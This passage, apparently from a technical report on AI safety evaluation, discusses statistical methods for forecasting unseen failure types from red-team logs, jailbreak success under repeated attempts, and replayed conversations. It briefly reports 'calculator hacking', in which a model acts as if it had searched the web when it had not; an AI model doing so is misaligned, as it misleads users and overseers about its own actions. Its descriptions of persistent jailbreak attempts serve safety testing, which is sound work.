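A kind of use that testers tried once is hardly better understood than one they never tried. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a measure for machine learning in general. It is the total probability, in deployment, of all situations with fewer than $\tau$ examples in the data:

$$B_n(\tau)=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x)<\tau\}.$$

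Here $P(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in deployment, $N_n(x)$ is the number of times $x$ appears among the $n$ examples, and the last factor is 1 if that number is below $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. With $\tau=1$, the measure is the probability that a situation in deployment does not appear in the data.

With $\tau=5$, they report a blind-spot mass of about 95% for movements recorded by wrist-worn sensors and for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis code. But they estimated $P(x)$ from the same samples, not from deployment. The hospital result therefore means that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a code shared by at most three other admissions. This method always gives zero at $\tau=1$, because a situation missing from the sample has an estimated probability of zero. The Good–Turing estimate would not have this problem.

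The agreement between the two results is also weak evidence of a general pattern, because the blind-spot mass depends on how finely the researchers divide the situations. In a second set of movement data, dividing 14 activities into 78 narrower situations increased the blind-spot mass. The 95% for wrist sensors came from an especially fine division.

The definition is more useful if $P(x)$ comes from production traffic and $N_n(x)$ from the red-team log. Suppose a developer sorts requests into 500 kinds and finds that the kinds with fewer than five red-team attempts make up 30% of production traffic. If the failure rate on the other 70% is 1%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 30.7%.

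Pal and colleagues also define a version that multiplies each situation's probability by a weight for the harm at stake. In an example with movement data, they give walking a weight of 0.2 and falls a weight of 1. Developers can assign such weights to known situations but not to failure types nobody has seen.

### Why the number of types doesn't measure harm

Suppose two companies test different email agents, and each gets a log with the same counts as the running example. Both companies forecast about 11 new failure types in the next 1,000 attempts. Every failure in both logs cost about $100. Assume that deployment resembles testing and that unseen types have a total probability of 1.4% per run for both agents.

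| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an unseen failure costing $100 | 1.4% | 1.386% |
| Probability of an unseen failure costing $1 million | 0 | 0.014% |
| Expected cost of unseen types per run | $1.40 | about $141 |
| Expected cost over 1,000 runs | $1,400 | about $141,000 |

One failure type causes the hundredfold difference in expected harm. It has an 87% chance of never appearing in 1,000 attempts, so the company testing Agent B would probably have no record of it. It would probably not appear in the first 1,000 runs after release either, but there is a 13% chance that it would, causing a loss of at least a million dollars.

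The reasoning behind Good–Turing also gives an estimate of the expected cost, which is the total cost of the singletons divided by the number of attempts. For both logs this is 14 × $100 / 1,000, or $1.40. The method is nearly unbiased, so the average over many campaigns would be about right, but for Agent B almost no single campaign would give an estimate near $141. In about 12% of campaigns the million-dollar failure would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be about $1,000. In nearly all the others, it would be close to $1.40.

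A forecast of new types also counts each type once, even though every repeat causes more harm. In this example, the 11 or so new types would cause about 14 failures in the next 1,000 runs. A developer therefore needs a separate forecast for severe harms. If the log contains no examples of them, the evidential ceiling limits how much the log can change anyone's forecast.

### Forecasting harms that someone can name

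If a developer can name a severe harm in advance, the forecast can use prompts that nearly caused it. Jones and colleagues estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the probability that a response shows the harmful behaviour. This probability may be measurable even for a query that never produced the behaviour in testing.

Their forecast relies on a pattern in the highest of these probabilities. Suppose that the highest is typically $10^{-6}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be about −2.7 among 10,000 queries and −1.8 among 100,000, or probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues transform the ten highest probabilities so that the pattern becomes straight, then fit a line to them.

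They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. In most of these tests, the behaviour was one specific harmful output, whose probability they could calculate directly from the model.

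The horizon of 100 in these tests is far longer than is possible when forecasting new types. Forecasting that far depends on measuring a probability for every query and assuming a particular shape for the tail. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, consider an attacker who keeps trying the same harmful request until it works. They made 100 attempts at each of 159 requests and predicted the share that would succeed at least once in 1,000. The obvious method uses each request's observed success rate, which treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible. Feng and colleagues instead assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible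 family of distributions between 0 and 1. If $R_n$ is the share of requests that still fail after $n$ attempts, then for large $n$ and $N$

$$R_N\approx R_n\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ comes from the fitted distribution. For example, if 40% of requests resist 100 attempts and $\alpha=0.3$, about 20% should resist 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method.

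A beta distribution gives no weight to requests that can never succeed, so, like Ana's uniform prior, it predicts that every request will eventually work. This assumption was reasonable for the attacks that Feng and colleagues studied, which succeeded on 72% to 100% of requests within 1,000 attempts, but it may be wrong for a well-defended system. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted values describe the chosen set of requests and may differ for another.

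Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many prompts pass when sampled a few times but fail when sampled more. They collected five responses from Qwen 2.5 7B to each of 5,694 prompts, and 4,923 prompts produced no failures. In a separate run with 150 responses per prompt, 790 of those 4,923 prompts (16.0%) failed at least once. The overall failure rate was nearly the same in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled.

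Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a classifier on the five-response results to predict which clean prompts would fail later. Of the 10% it ranked as riskiest, 40.8% failed, which is 2.54 times the average for clean prompts. Choosing prompts similar to known failures did nearly as well, at 2.40 times the average. But three quarters of the clean prompts that later failed were outside the classifier's top 10%, and the researchers say that a low score does not show that a prompt is safe. They have not shown that the ranking works on production traffic.

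Some of the hidden failures may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000 would flag 14% of harmless prompts at least once over 150 responses per prompt. The judge's false-alarm rate may have been lower, since only 3.8% of clean prompts later failed for a second model, Gemma 3n E4B.

The expected number of failures in deployment also depends on the definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful responses, while the broadest also counts responses that fail to refuse or make no sense. The models' relative failure rates changed with the definition.

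### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues reduce the gap between testing and use by taking their test inputs from users. They select real conversations with an earlier model, remove everything after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. Automated graders then count known kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI now uses this method alongside red teaming in its pre-release safety reviews.

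The researchers compared the simulation with a benchmark of difficult prompts, looking at kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the benchmark did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, these forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model.

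The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

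The study also tested the prediction that no new type of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT responses. A type that occurs at that frequency should appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000 responses, and has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times. An automated audit found no new types for GPT-5.4. The conclusion that none exceeds this frequency assumes that the audit detects every type that appears at least ten times and that there are at most ten new types. The main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have detected calculator hacking in an earlier model, but that behaviour was fairly common.

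Even if both assumptions hold, an undiscovered type of failure could occur nearly 30 times per million responses. The sample also excluded business customers, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Williams and colleagues add that old conversations may not reveal failures that depend on new abilities.

### What developers report

Developers' published results mostly compare a new model with an old one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the new model drew about half as many flags for the more serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had shown a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. The system card for Mythos 5 and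 Fable 5 also reports internal and external red teaming of their cybersecurity safeguards.

The main safety benchmarks for OpenAI's Astra use deliberately difficult prompts, and OpenAI says that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. A September update added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. For automated attackers that adjust their strategy, OpenAI reports how often the model resists all of $n$ attacks, which is more relevant to a persistent attacker than the result of a single attempt. However, it ran these jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the deployed system.

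None of these figures is an estimate of how many new failure types further testing would find. The prediction that Williams and colleagues tested comes closer, because it sets a frequency above which there should be no new types.

### A statement for a release report

A forecast needs the kind of definitions that Chouldechova and colleagues ask for alongside success rates. Without them, nobody can tell which future observations would count for or against the forecast. The following statement gives these definitions for the running example, with a few invented details.

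| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System version | Email agent 2.3, with the instructions, tools and filters planned for release. The developer changed nothing during testing. |
| Source of attempts | Four hired testers made 1,000 runs, each from a fresh start. They used forged invitations in 800 and attachments in 200. |
| Type definition | Two failures have the same type if the developer expects one repair to stop both. The log contains 100 failures of 30 types, and 14 types appeared once. |
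| Horizon | 1, meaning another 1,000 attempts by the same testers in the same proportions. |
| Predictive interval | About 11 new types, with a 95% range of 4 to 18. |
| Prior | Uniform for the failure rate. For failure types, equal weights on a Dirichlet process (θ = 14.2) and two Pitman–Yor processes (σ = 0.2, θ = 9.3 and σ = 0.4, θ = 4.5), with parameters chosen using the same log. |
| What the forecast leaves out | Ordinary use, untried attack strategies, failures that appear after a repair, and the severity of new types. It gives no upper limit on the total number of types. |

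If a developer also wants to make a claim about users, they need a second statement, based on a beta test or production traffic, with a separate forecast for each severe harm.
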